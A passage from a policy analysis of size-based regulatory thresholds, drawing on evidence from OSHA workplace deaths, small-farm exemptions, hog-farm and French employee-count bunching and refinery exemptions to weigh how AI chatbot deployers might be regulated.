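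| Employees in the firm | At its sites with 1–19 workers | At sites in the same size class as the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 20–49 | 21.7 | 2.3 |
| 50–99 | 24.3 | 2.5 |
| 100–249 | 22.7 | 2.4 |
| 250–499 | 14.5 | 2.8 |
| 500–999 | 21.4 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 or more | 8.2 | 1.1 |

The most dangerous places to work were small sites belonging to medium-sized firms. At sites with fewer than 20 people, workers whose firm had 20 to 49 employees were about six times as likely to die as workers whose firm had only that one site.

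In manufacturing, small firms were more dangerous than very large ones but not much more dangerous than medium-sized ones. Below 1,000 employees, most of the sites in the right-hand column are their firm's only site, and their death rates hardly differ. A manufacturer with 15 workers on one site was only slightly more dangerous per worker than one with 700. The firm totals in the full RAND report show a similar pattern. Firms with fewer than 20 employees had 3.3 deaths per 100,000 workers, firms in the classes from 20 to 999 had between 2.5 and 3.1, and firms with 1,000 or more had 1.4.

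All of these rates exclude logging, which official statistics then counted as manufacturing. Logging is extremely dangerous, and tiny firms do much of it. With logging included, the rate for the smallest firms' small sites doubles to 6.9. The rate for small sites in firms with 20 to 49 employees rises to 33.1, and the rate for those in firms with 1,000 or more is 7.7. Small sites are still safest when they are the whole firm. A headcount rule would treat a ten-person logging crew and a ten-person printing shop alike, even though the industry matters much more than the headcount.

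### How far to trust the RAND result

RAND had expected small firms to be more dangerous because they pay lower OSHA fines, their insurance premiums depend less on their own accident record, and they find it harder to borrow money for safer equipment. RAND could think of only one explanation for the smallest firms' good record, which was that the owner is often on site and may care more about the workers than a hired manager would. RAND calls this speculative and had no direct evidence for it.

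The high rates for medium-sized firms may be partly due to misclassification. The death counts came from OSHA's files, where inspectors recorded whatever a company official told them about the size of the site and the firm, while the worker counts came from the Census Bureau. Few manufacturers with 20 to 49 employees have a separate small site, so the rate of 33.1 is based on 80 deaths among roughly 24,000 workers. Suppose 50 of those 80 people worked for firms with a single site, and the official gave the size of the crew instead of the whole site. The correct rate for the small sites would then be about 12. Moving the 50 deaths to the single-site firms would raise their rate only from 2.3 to 2.7, because they had so many more workers.

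RAND thought errors of this kind were unlikely to cause major problems, since its size classes were broad. It also ran a second analysis that avoids the mismatch by taking the sizes of all sites, with and without deaths, from OSHA's inspection files. This analysis covered manufacturing industries with high injury rates from 1984 to 1995. The risk of death again fell steeply as sites got larger. Among sites of the same size, the risk tended to rise with firm size up to 1,000 employees, and the largest firms, those with 1,000 or more, still had a higher risk than the smallest. The difference between the smallest and largest firms was statistically significant, but many of the other differences between firm sizes were not. The routine inspections used for comparison did not cover sites with fewer than 11 workers, so the analysis is least informative about the smallest employers.

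The finding about small sites is the more reliable of the two. It held within most narrowly defined industries, including eight of the nine manufacturing industries that RAND examined in detail. British surveys found something similar. In a 1998 survey, doubling the number of employees at a workplace went with a 33% fall in reported injuries. Another British study found more serious injuries at workplaces that belonged to larger firms than at independent ones. This agrees with RAND's surprising result, but the study had few cases and did not account for industry. Some evidence also points the other way. *Does the Small Farm Exemption Cost Lives?* (Somervell and Conway, 2011) cites a later study of oil and gas workers, along with RAND's, as showing substantially higher injury rates at small companies or sites.

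In the short version of their RAND study, Mendeloff and colleagues write that greater non-compliance at small workplaces can explain most of the difference in death rates between small and large ones. The full report attributes only "some part" of the difference to non-compliance, and this more cautious claim fits the citation data better. In manufacturing, in states where federal OSHA inspects workplaces, inspectors cited serious violations after 72% of deaths at the smallest sites and 54% at the largest. In states with their own inspectors, the shares were 60% and 67%. A citation also doesn't prove that the violation caused the death.

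The study also provides little evidence on whether exemptions make small sites more dangerous. RAND observes that from 1984 death rates fell at least as much at sites exempt from routine inspection as at larger ones, and takes this as a reason to doubt that ending the exemption would help. But the exemption was in force for many years, so it could have kept death rates at exempt sites higher than they would otherwise have been, even as they fell. A better test would compare places with and without the exemption.

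### Farms with and without the exemption

Small farms offer something close to that test. Congress has barred federal enforcement on them since 1976, but states that run their own safety programmes can inspect them at their own expense. California, Oregon and Washington do so.

Somervell and Conway, who worked at the federal research institute for workplace safety, compared farming death rates in those three states with rates elsewhere from 1993 to 2007. The rates elsewhere were higher every year, at about 1.6 to 3 times those in the three states. The table compares the three states with the states where federal OSHA covers private employers, for the years in which Somervell and Conway also studied other industries. Rates are deaths per 100,000 workers.

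| Year | Farm deaths, three states | Farm deaths, federal OSHA states | Ratio for farming | Ratio for all other industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 11.4 | 27.9 | 2.45 | 1.38 |
| 2004 | 13.1 | 28.6 | 2.18 | 1.44 |
| 2005 | 17.0 | 28.4 | 1.67 | 1.52 |
| 2006 | 17.5 | 28.6 | 1.63 | 1.26 |
| 2007 | 10.8 | 26.4 | 2.43 | 1.43 |

The last column shows that the three states were also safer in industries where no farm exemption applies. Something else about these states must matter, so the exemption probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Dividing the farm ratio by the ratio for other industries is a crude way to remove this general difference, and it leaves a ratio of between 1.1 and 1.8, depending on the year. This may remove too much, because refusing to exempt small farms may, as Somervell and Conway suggest, be part of a more active approach to safety that also benefits other workers.

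The kinds of fatal accident are some evidence that enforcement matters. The three states had lower death rates from tractors and machinery, which farm safety standards cover, but not from highway crashes, where OSHA has little influence. However, flatter land or newer equipment could produce the same pattern.

The most serious weakness is that the data don't include farm size, so Somervell and Conway could not tell whether the extra deaths happened on exempt farms, on large farms that OSHA could inspect anyway, or on family farms with no employees, where the law doesn't apply. They also list differences in crops, terrain, farming methods and workers' ages. Oregon and Washington both inspected small farms, yet their rates for 2003–2007 were 17.1 and 9.7, so such differences can be large. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, adds that dairy farms on the West Coast tend to be larger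 than those in the Midwest and East. If large farms are safer for other reasons, the comparison would exaggerate the effect of inspections.

Somervell and Conway estimated that about 1,000 fewer people would have died over five years if the whole country had matched the three states. They called the figure rough and said their data could not establish the cause. The Rural Blog (2018) later overstated the finding, reporting that the study had concluded that lifting the exemption would reduce deaths. I think the exemption probably causes some deaths, because exempt farms have almost no reason to fear an inspector, but the number could be a small fraction of 1,000.

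The same three states still appear to be the exceptions. The Rural Blog described them as the only ones that regularly inspected small farms, and ProPublica later found that "at least" these three inspect farms of every size. Some states with their own programmes, such as Vermont, copy the federal exemption. In 2009 a machine on a small Vermont dairy farm caught the clothing of a worker, José Obeth Santiz Cruz, and strangled him. The state sent two inspectors, who found that the farm had too few employees for them to investigate.

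That case points to a harm from the exemption that exists however death rates at small and large firms compare. ProPublica counted 44 deaths, injuries and complaints on dairy farms since 2005 that OSHA offices said they could not investigate. Each investigation might have shown other farmers how to prevent another accident. Nobody officially records the causes of deaths on small farms in general, and safety advocates quoted by The Rural Blog make the same point about those deaths.

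### Chemical accidents

Most of the people in these statistics are workers. Chemical plants are a closer match for AI in one respect, because a leak can injure people who have never worked there. EPA's Risk Management Program covers any facility that holds more than a set amount of a listed chemical, such as 2,500 pounds of chlorine or 10,000 pounds of ammonia, no matter how few people it employs. The facility must file a plan that lists its serious accidents over the past five years and gives the number of full-time employees on site.

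Early studies of these plans generally found that facilities with more employees and larger stocks of chemicals were more likely to have had an accident. The studies counted accidents per facility rather than per worker, so they don't necessarily contradict the figures for deaths at work. Suppose that a plant with 500 workers has an accident every 5 years and a depot with 5 workers has one every 50. The plant has ten times as many accidents as the depot but 100 times as many workers, so its accident rate per worker is a tenth of the depot's.

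Neighbors would care about the rate per facility and how far the gas would travel, while the depot's employees would care about the rate per worker. Neither rate shows whether a small company runs its plant less carefully than a large one. A plan names the facility's parent company but doesn't give the parent's headcount, so a researcher would have to match the plans with company records to separate an independent depot from one that belongs to an oil company. RAND's results make it unwise to assume that the two are equally safe.

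### From workers to customers

We can infer almost nothing about AI from the size of these differences. People die at small factories because of machines, falls and electricity, and there is no reason to expect chatbots to produce the same ratios. Some of the reasoning does apply to AI, though, and we can learn from why some of it doesn't.

The strongest argument for leaving small workplaces alone is that few people work in them. RAND gives the example of a 10-employee site where each worker faces five times the risk of a worker at a 150-employee site. An inspection that cut the risk by the same percentage at both would prevent three times as many injuries at the larger site. A factory's headcount determines whether it is a small employer, and is also a fair count of the people in danger. The argument fails for Firm A because it has far fewer staff than Firm B but thirty times as many conversations.

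RAND's distinction between sites and firms applies roughly to AI as well. Firm B may have 5,000 employees, but perhaps only three of them run the chatbot, in an office far from anyone senior. That team resembles a small site of a larger firm, which in manufacturing was more dangerous than a small firm whose owner worked on site. The comparison is only suggestive, because RAND could not confirm its explanation and team size may not matter in the same way for software. But it is a reason not to assume that a large deployer gives its chatbot as much attention as the company's size would allow. A regulator could ask how many people look after the system and whether any of them can switch it off.

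Under-reporting is likely to be worse for AI. An injured worker knows the accident happened at work, and often has a compensation claim to prove it. A customer who falls ill after a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine may never connect the two, and the firm may never hear about it. Small deployers would probably under-report more than large ones, as small workplaces do, because they have fewer people to notice problems and learn the reporting rules. If a regulator used those reports to decide which kinds of chatbot were low-risk, it could repeat OSHA's mistake by excusing the firms that had recorded the least.

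Deaths at work were a better guide than injuries because OSHA requires employers of every size to report them and investigates many of them. An AI regulator could give more weight to serious harms than to minor complaints. But serious harms from any one small deployer would be rare, and at first there might be too few to compare firms of different sizes. Testing a sample of small and large deployers' chatbots with the same questions would produce an answer much sooner, and wouldn't depend on what the firms chose to record.

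## How firms respond to size thresholds

Some firms respond to a size threshold by changing their size, or the size they report, to stay below it. When the United States tightened its pollution rules for large hog farms, new farms opened just under the limit. In France, many firms with more than 50 employees declared 49. AI deployers could do the same. They could also stay under an employee limit without trying, because software can do work that would otherwise need more staff.

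### Five ways to stay below a limit

Suppose a law exempts AI deployers with fewer than 50 employees.

| Response | Example | Does it leave a cluster of firms just below 50? |
|---|---|---|
| Staying small | A firm with 49 employees turns down a contract rather than hire | Yes |
| Entering below the limit | A start-up plans its business around 45 employees | Yes |
| Splitting into affiliates | A firm of 80 becomes two companies of 40 | Only if the new companies are close to 50 |
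| Using contractors | A firm of 60 moves its customer support to an agency | Yes, if it cuts its own staff only as far as it must |
| Misreporting | A firm of 55 reports 49 | Only in the reported figures |

A firm that turns down work to stay under a size threshold exposes fewer people to its chatbot, though the people it turns away may go to another exempt firm. If the firm instead splits in two or reports a false number, it exposes as many people as before, and they have less protection.

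Economists look for avoidance by counting firms of each size. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, so they fit a curve to the counts well away from the threshold and compare it with the actual counts nearby. Suppose a rule applies from 50 employees. If the curve predicts 1,000 firms with 45 to 49 employees and there are 1,080, the extra 80 are probably staying small to avoid the rule.

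Often there are also few firms just above the threshold. Suppose reaching 50 employees costs a firm $20,000 a year, and each extra employee adds $4,000 to its annual profit. A firm with 50 employees then makes less than it did with 49, and doesn't get back to its earlier profit until it has 54, so few firms would choose to have between 50 and 53.

Bunching just below a size threshold doesn't show how firms stay under it or whether anyone is less safe as a result. It also doesn't include firms that split into pieces far below the threshold, and it can happen for reasons other than avoiding the rules.

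### Hog farms and the 2,500-head limit

Hog farms store manure in lagoons and spread it on fields, and heavy rain can wash it into rivers. In 2003 the EPA tightened its Clean Water Act rules for farms with at least 2,500 hogs weighing 55 pounds or more. These farms had to apply for a permit and spread no more manure than their crops could absorb. The 2,500-hog threshold stayed the same, so researchers could look for changes in farm size after it became more expensive to operate above it.

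In *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (2011), Sneeringer and Key found that some livestock farms avoided environmental rules, mainly by opening just below the size limit. Their later summary, *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size* (2012), compares the 2002 and 2007 farm censuses. In 2002, the number of farms changed smoothly across the 2,500-head limit, but by 2007 it changed sharply there. About 8% of the farms near the limit that the rules could have covered had avoided them, and the share reached 23% in some states.

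The rate of avoidance among new farms was 10.5%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Going Half Hog* (2012). A new farm can choose its size before it builds, while an existing one has already paid for its barns. The rate was around 20% in Ohio and Missouri but under 3% in Nebraska and Wisconsin. States apply and enforce the federal rules differently, and Sneeringer and Key could not tell which rules farmers were avoiding.

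Barn size, as well as regulation, could lead hog farms to cluster just under the limit. A standard modern barn holds 1,200 hogs, so a farm with two barns has 2,400. An early draft of the study, Sneeringer and Key (2010), *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture*, measured how far the number of farms with 2,400 to 2,499 hogs exceeded the prediction, then subtracted the average excess at 1,200 and 3,600 hogs, where farmers had no such limit to avoid. Some excess remained, so barn size probably doesn't explain all of the clustering.

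The threshold may have done considerable harm to the environment even though only 8% of these farms avoided the stricter rules.

### What happened to Iowa's rivers

*Size-based regulation and water quality* (Chen, Lade and colleagues, 2025) matched the records of Iowa hog farms with readings from pollution monitors downstream. After the 2003 rules, ammonia fell by 6–8 percentage points downstream of large farms. The drop was largest in months of heavy rain, as expected if the rules reduced spills and runoff. Phosphorus and dissolved oxygen levels improved little or not at all.

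Chen, Lade and colleagues found that pollution rose downstream of mid-sized farms, which were exempt from the new rules and were growing in number relative to large farms. They could not distinguish the rules' overall effect on water quality from zero.

In Ohio State University's *Study Uncovers the Impact of Clean Water Act Regulations on Water Quality* (2025), Chen says that the regulations encouraged many small and mid-sized operations to enter the industry below the size cutoff, and that their growth offset the gains at large farms. EPA had expected cleaner water to justify what the rules cost farmers. Lade concludes that the rules "probably deserve a rethink".

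The rules may not have caused all of that growth. If only about 8% of farms near the limit avoided the rules, other forces were probably helping mid-sized farms too, although the bunching estimate would miss farms that opened well below the limit. Some farms exempt from the federal rules also still had to follow state rules. Iowa requires a manure management plan from farms with more than about 1,250 hogs, according to Agricultural Policy Review's *Environmental Regulation of Hog Feeding Operations*. So some exempt farms polluted the water even though they had to plan what to do with their manure. A separate study by Palandri also detects pollution from livestock operations below the federal permit threshold.

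The same thing could happen with chatbots. Suppose large deployers handle 80% of all conversations about medicines, exempt deployers handle the other 20%, and both start with the same rate of harm. If a new law cuts the large deployers' rate by 7%, total harm falls by 5.6%. A 28% increase in the exempt deployers' conversations would cancel that gain, and small chatbots could grow that much far faster than anyone can build barns. A regulator that measured only the firms it regulated would miss the added harm and report a success.

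### France's 50-employee threshold

French firms take on several obligations when they reach 50 employees. For most of the period that researchers have studied, these included setting up a works council (a body of elected staff representatives), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, estimated that the obligations cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

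Researchers estimated the cost of France's 50-employee threshold from the number of firms of each size in tax data. A graph of the number of firms against their size is normally a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales. The French graph has a bulge just below 50 employees and a dip just above. The line then resumes at a lower level, as if each worker at a firm above the threshold cost 2.3% more.

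In the model, a manager of ability α who employs n workers at wage w earns

αf(n) − wn, if n is 49 or less

αf(n) − wτn − F, if n is 50 or more

Here f(n) is the output of n workers before taking the manager's ability into account, τ is one plus the hidden tax, and F is a fixed cost. The best managers accept the cost and run larger firms, while slightly less able ones stop at 49 workers. The estimate of F is negative, at −0.94 of a worker's yearly wage, perhaps because firms benefit a little from the information they have to collect. The total cost is therefore about a fifth of one worker's yearly wage at 50 employees and about 1.4 workers' yearly wages at 100.

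Garicano and colleagues estimate that size-based rules cost the French economy 3.4% of GDP. The estimate is that high because French wages are slow to fall, so some people lose their jobs instead. If wages could fall freely, the loss would be 1.3%, nearly all of it the cost of complying rather than lost output. Small firms gain because they pay lower wages and have none of the obligations. The estimate leaves out wider benefits, such as any savings in public healthcare from accidents that the safety committees prevent.

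An AI law would probably cost far less than 3.4% of GDP, because it would cover fewer firms and much of the French loss comes from unemployment. The hidden tax was also smallest in business services, at 0.8%, and that sector would include many AI deployers.

### How much of the bunching was false

The French estimate also has a more basic problem. The cluster of firms at 49 employees appears in their tax returns but not in their payroll records. *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025), a note for the French government's policy institute, reports that in 2018, tax returns showed 1,213 firms with 49 employees and 537 with 50. The payroll declarations that firms make for social security showed no such drop.

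*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) used payroll records from 2002 to 2015 to recalculate how many employees each firm should have reported on its tax return. Many firms of every size reported the wrong number, but the share that reported too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% around the 50-employee threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, a pattern that careless mistakes would not produce.

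Firms risked little by reporting a false size, because the number on the tax return rarely affected their taxes and officials didn't check it. False reporting was useful because that number was often the only one the public could see, so unions and employees had little else to go on when they wanted to know whether a firm owed them a works council. The share of firms with a works council, or at least an attempt to elect one, jumped from about 25% to 60% when *declared* size reached 50. The share did not jump when size measured from payroll figures reached 50, although the law's own definition of size was much closer to the payroll measure.

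Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting could explain much, citing heavy fines, the 2,190 inspectors France employed in 2009, and signs of real change near the threshold, such as more investment per worker and longer hours. Askenazy and colleagues reply that the fines didn't apply to this employee count. Misreporting may also explain part of the higher investment per worker. If a firm with 55 employees reports 49, dividing its investment by 49 overstates investment per worker by 12%.

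There is still some sign of firms really avoiding the 50-employee threshold. Mikayelyan and colleagues found about 4,400 more firms with 30 to 49 employees than a straight line would predict, and these firms grew slightly more slowly than others. If all of them had crossed the threshold, France would have had 13% more firms with at least 50 employees in 2022. But an excess that starts at 30 employees could have other causes, and firm sizes need not follow a straight line exactly.

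Mikayelyan and colleagues found no sign in the French records that firms near the threshold were creating subsidiaries, replacing workers with machines, or taking on more interns and apprentices, who don't count towards the limit. They lacked the data to check for subcontracting, but earlier research they cite found that between 1984 and 2003 industrial firms used it to avoid thresholds.

The 3.4% figure is therefore probably too high, because it treats false reports as real firm sizes and assumes that firms above the threshold obey the law. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms declaring 49 employees grew about as much as those declaring 50 or more. The obligations did cost firms money, as yearly profits were around €6,400 per employee at firms declaring 40 to 49 employees and €5,300 at those above the threshold. For a firm of 50, that is a difference of about €55,000 a year, most of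 which seems to have gone to workers through profit-sharing and the works council.

### Other thresholds

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* (2025) mentions similar evidence from Italian labour law and from American public companies whose duties depend on their market value. None of this research covers OSHA's limit of ten employees for injury logs or the GDPR's limit of 250 for data records, so whether firms bunch at either limit is an open question.

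There is reason to expect little bunching at either threshold, because not having to keep an injury log saves a firm little and the GDPR exemption has excused very few firms. Bunching would also be hard to detect at 250 employees. Mikayelyan and colleagues left out France's 250-employee threshold partly because only a few dozen firms were close to it.

### Small refineries with large owners

A large firm can fall below a size threshold without changing anything if the law measures only part of its business. The US Renewable Fuel Standard requires refiners to blend biofuel into their petrol and diesel or buy credits from others. Small refineries can ask for an exemption if the rule would cause them "disproportionate economic hardship", a phrase that EPA says the law does not define. A refinery is small if it processes an average of no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day over a year,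 whatever the size of the firm that owns it.

That definition applies to individual refineries rather than their owners, so an oil company with several refineries can seek exemptions for its smallest ones. In 2018, Reuters reported that the EPA had exempted three refineries owned by Andeavor, then one of the largest refiners in the country.

EPA grants most exemption requests at least in part. In August 2025 it ruled on 175 petitions from 38 refineries, granting 63 in full and 77 in part (EPA, 2025). A year later it gave full exemptions to 18 of 34 petitioners and half exemptions to another 11, according to Feed & Grain's *EPA exempts 1.76 billion RINs for refineries*. (RINs are the compliance credits.) But in another set of decisions that month, it ruled three petitioners ineligible because their refineries did not qualify as small, as Heller (2026) reports in *EPA allows new exemptions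 from biofuel mandate*.

One argument for ignoring who owns a refinery is that a small one may have high costs per barrel under any owner, and may close if the owner won't subsidise it. But a large owner can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff across all its refineries, so the argument about fixed costs is weaker for its small refinery than for an independent one.

The same problem would arise if an AI law counted only the employees of the company that runs a chatbot. Firm B, a firm of 5,000, could move its medicines chatbot into a subsidiary with three employees. The subsidiary would be exempt, although its parent could easily afford to comply.

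### Automation under a headcount limit

French firms with close to 50 employees showed no sign of replacing workers with machines, but those data end in 2022, before AI agents could do much office work. Unlike a machine tool, which is expensive and does one job, an AI agent can answer customers, write code and keep accounts for a monthly fee.

Suppose Firm A uses agents for all of this and grows from 3 million conversations a year to 30 million, while its staff grows from 12 to 20. At an error rate of one in ten thousand, its dangerous conversations rise from 300 a year to 3,000, yet the firm is still far below a limit of 50 employees. The firm has not tried to avoid the law, and its growth would have made sense without the law.

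Economists would not find such firms by looking for bunching, because their staff numbers would be spread across values like 12, 20 or 35, with no cluster at 49. The threshold could therefore cover a shrinking share of the risk while the distribution of firm sizes showed nothing unusual.

Counting employees also discourages the few firms close to the limit from hiring people to check their AI's output. If a firm has 49 employees and its next hire would be a pharmacist to review its chatbot's answers, that hire would trigger all the duties, while adding an AI agent to write marketing emails would trigger none. If the limit were on conversations instead, the firm could hire any number of reviewers and stay exempt, but it would have to turn users away to stay under the limit.

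### Remedies

Counting affiliates together addresses the most obvious way to avoid a size threshold, which is to split a firm into smaller companies. The EU does this when it decides whether a firm is an SME, and French courts can treat several companies as one unit and add up their employees. For a medicines chatbot, the law should add up conversations as well as staff across the group, or a firm could stay under the threshold by offering the same model under several names. Counting affiliates still doesn't cover independent contractors, or a large company that licenses a risky chatbot to a small firm it doesn't own.

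Look-back periods stop firms from dipping below a limit just before someone counts. OSHA exempts an employer from keeping a log only if it had no more than ten employees at any time in the previous year, which is easy to check. France's rule in 2015 was harder to check. A firm had to set up a works council once it had at least 50 full-time-equivalent employees in 12 months of the previous three years, and outsiders could not get the records needed to work this out. Askenazy and colleagues describe a profit-sharing case, settled by the courts in 2017, that depended on whether a firm had 50.31 or 49.98 employees in November 2004.

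Some laws give growing firms time to adjust. Since 2020, most of the French obligations have applied only after a firm has been at or above the threshold for five years in a row, and one full year below it restarts the count. In *Amendement no 702* (2019), Potier, Battistel and other Socialist members of parliament warned that firms would plan several years ahead to avoid their duties. They proposed three years instead, but the National Assembly rejected the change. Mikayelyan and colleagues found no effect of the new rule on firm sizes by 2022. But a firm that crossed the threshold in 2020 would not have completed five years until the end of 2024, so their data end too early to show whether firms drop below the threshold on purpose to restart the count.

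A five-year grace period would be far too long for AI, because Character.AI had 20 million monthly users about two years after launching its chatbots. Six months or a year might be reasonable for an impact assessment, but there is little reason to delay testing, since a fast-growing chatbot puts more people at risk each month.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center recommends phasing in costs more gradually as firms grow. Suppose a law requires $60,000 of checks a year from any deployer that handles at least 600,000 conversations a year, and each conversation earns the firm 10 cents of profit. A firm just under the limit would have to double to 1.2 million conversations before growth raised its profit. If the law instead added $15,000 of checks at 600,000 conversations and again at 800,000, 1 million and 1.2 million, the firm would first profit from growing at 750,000.

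The firm would then face a similar but much smaller obstacle at 800,000 conversations. The drawback is that a chatbot with 750,000 conversations would get only a quarter of the checks. More steps also make a law harder to follow, which is partly why France grouped its thresholds at 11, 50 and 250 employees in 2020. Steps suit duties that divide easily, such as reviewing conversations, but they work less well for a test before release, because half a test may miss the dangerous answer.

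None of these remedies helps if firms can make up the number they report. French firms were much more accurate on payroll declarations, where mistakes brought fines, than on tax returns that nobody checked. An AI regulator could likewise look for a count that someone else already keeps. The supplier of a hosted model bills for each request, so an inspector could use its invoices to catch a deployer that underreported its traffic. A firm that runs downloaded weights on its own computers has no such invoices, so the inspector would have to rely on the firm's logs or on rougher signs such as app downloads and customer payments.

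## Giving small deployers different duties

Lawmakers can ease the burden on small deployers by changing a duty instead of removing it. The law can tie the duty to how many people use a chatbot and what they use it for, move part of the testing to the company that supplied the model, shorten the forms, or offer advice and supervised trials. Most of these arrangements give firms less reason to stay below a size limit than an exemption would. How well they protect the public depends on who does the testing and whether anyone checks it.

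### Duties that grow with use

Some duties need no size threshold because their cost rises only with use of the firm's product. Suppose one in a hundred conversations with a medicines chatbot concerns a suspected overdose, and a pharmacist reviews each of these. If a review takes five minutes and the pharmacist costs $60 an hour, each review costs $5. If it prevents $10 of harm, the figure assumed earlier for a check on overdoses, it is worth requiring at every firm. Firm A, with 12 staff and 3 million conversations a year, would pay $150,000 for 30,000 reviews. Firm B, with 5,000 staff and 100,000 conversations a year, would pay $5,000 for 1,000 reviews.

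Splitting into smaller companies or hiring fewer people wouldn't lower either firm's bill, but having a chatbot that failed to recognise overdose questions would. A regulator would therefore need to ask the chatbot some of these questions and check whether it passed them to a pharmacist. A firm that couldn't afford a pharmacist could have the chatbot decline overdose questions and give the number of a poisons helpline instead.

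Scaling a duty by use does not reduce fixed costs, such as writing test questions about medicines. Firms need some way to share these costs.

### Testing a shared model once

Suppose 1,000 deployers build medicines chatbots on the same base model, and each has 100,000 conversations a year, as Firm B does. A check that costs $60,000 prevents 10 cents of harm per conversation. If every deployer runs its own check, together they spend $60 million to prevent $10 million of harm.

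Now suppose the supplier runs one check on the base model for $1 million. It is only half as effective as the firms' own checks, because the supplier doesn't know how each firm will adapt the model, so it prevents $5 million of harm. That is half the benefit for a sixtieth of the cost. The check would break even with 200 deployers of this size, or with all 1,000 if it were only a tenth as effective as the firms' own checks.

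Deployers could add a cheap test of their own fine-tuned models, using shared questions written by a pharmacists' association or a regulator. By the earlier estimate, generating and screening 30,000 answers costs about $420, and a day of a pharmacist's time to read the doubtful ones costs $480. Two runs a year would cost $1,800. If writing and updating the questions cost $200,000 a year, each deployer's share would bring its total to $2,000. The shared test is assumed to prevent another 2.5 cents of harm per conversation.

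| Arrangement for 1,000 deployers | Cost | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each runs a $60,000 check | $60 million | $10 million | −$50 million |
| Supplier's check only | $1 million | $5 million | $4 million |
| Supplier's check and shared test | $3 million | $7.5 million | $4.5 million |

Sharing also changes which firms should run the expensive check. On its own, that check breaks even at 600,000 conversations a year. If the supplier's check already prevents half of what the expensive check would have prevented, the break-even point doubles to 1.2 million. The shared test doubles it again, to 2.4 million. Firm A still handles more conversations than that, while Firm B handles far fewer.

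Shared questions give every firm the same blind spots. If nobody thought to ask about a dangerous combination of two medicines, all 1,000 chatbots could get it wrong. But once one firm reports the mistake, the association can add the question to every firm's test. The association would also have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, or firms would train their models on the answers and learn very little from a good score.

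### What the supplier cannot see

A supplier that tests only its base model will miss whatever fine-tuning does to it. A supplier that hosts the fine-tuning can at least rerun its test on each customer's finished model, but one that only publishes its weights can't.

Even a hosting supplier may not know what a model is for. Training examples about opening hours and refunds could come from a shoe shop or a pharmacy, but the pharmacy's customers will also ask about medicines. The law could require each deployer to tell its supplier the intended use in a sentence or two. This would let the supplier choose suitable questions, but it would not ensure that the supplier noticed if the use changed.

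Deployers may also treat the supplier's check as a reason to stop testing. In the example, the check prevents 5 cents of harm per conversation. If it led firms to drop tests that had been preventing 6 cents of harm, the public would be worse off, though everyone involved would believe it was better off.

Suppliers can use their contracts to pass the risk back to deployers. Meta licenses Llama 3 "as is" and leaves users to judge whether it suits their purpose. Contracts for hosted software often cap the supplier's liability at a year's fees. If Firm B paid $2,000 a year for its model under such a cap, it could recover at most $2,000 from the supplier after a $50,000 injury. The supplier would have little financial reason to test well, and a small deployer lacks the bargaining power to change the terms.

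A lawmaker could deal with this by making the supplier's testing a legal duty that no contract can waive. Colorado's 2026 act requires developers of covered systems to give their customers documentation but doesn't require anyone to test. Responsibility for an accident could depend on whether the base model gives the same dangerous answer as the fine-tuned one. If it does, the supplier should have found the problem, and otherwise the deployer should have.

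This would work less well for free downloads. A developer that earns nothing from its weights might stop publishing them rather than pay $1 million to test them for medical use. It seems more sensible to let developers publish untested weights if they clearly label them as untested, and to require more testing from any firm that deploys such a model to the public.

### Shorter forms

Most of the relief that smaller firms have received is simpler paperwork. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems must accept the EU's simplified forms for technical documentation. Without that rule, a cautious assessor could still ask for the long version.

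For a chatbot like Firm B's, the law could go further and accept a one-page form that lists the model and version, its intended use, the test results before and after fine-tuning, the number of conversations, and the name of the person who can switch the chatbot off. The firm would keep the raw test answers and the logs, which software can save automatically. An inspector could then check whether the firm had run the test, so regulators could still enforce the conduct duty with shorter forms.

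But shorter forms alone won't save much, since record-keeping is a small part of the estimated cost of each high-risk system. ACT, a trade group for small technology firms that counts Apple among its sponsors, makes a similar complaint in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026). It welcomes the simplified documentation but says that firms still lack the templates and practical tools it had asked for, and that postponing a deadline doesn't reduce the eventual cost of compliance. It also warns that there may be too few assessors when the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

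A shared test would be one such tool. It would also relieve small firms of more expense than a shorter form can.

### Advice compared with inspection

A regulator could advise small deployers and rarely or never inspect them. Washington State has both advised and inspected employers for decades, so there is some evidence on whether advice prevents as many accidents as inspection does. Its inspectors can fine employers, while its consultants don't and usually visit because the employer asked.

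The best-known early study is by Baggs and colleagues (2003). The Institute for Work & Health's *The effectiveness of targeted labour inspections in occupational health and safety* reports the study's results for businesses at fixed sites, such as factories and shops. In the year after an inspection, compensation claims fell from 4.18 to 3.03 per 100 full-time workers. Adjusted for firm size and earlier claims, the fall was 22.5% at inspected sites and 7% at the others. But the inspected sites started with three times as many claims, and a firm with an unusually bad record often improves even without an inspection.

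*DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2022-2023* (Foley, 2025) gives newer figures from the same state programme, averaging the changes in claim rates over five years of annual studies.

| Type of business | After an inspection | After a consultation | After neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed site | −21.8% | −21.3% | −1.2% |
| No fixed site, such as construction | −6.8% | +13.8% | −3.1% |

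At fixed sites, advice now looks as effective as inspection, though from 1999 to 2008 claims fell by an average of 4.9% after consultations and 11.2% after inspections. The rise in construction and similar industries is hard to explain and may be chance, since only 42 consultations there qualified for the latest annual study. A bigger problem is that employers who ask for advice presumably want to improve, so the figures don't measure how advice would affect reluctant employers.

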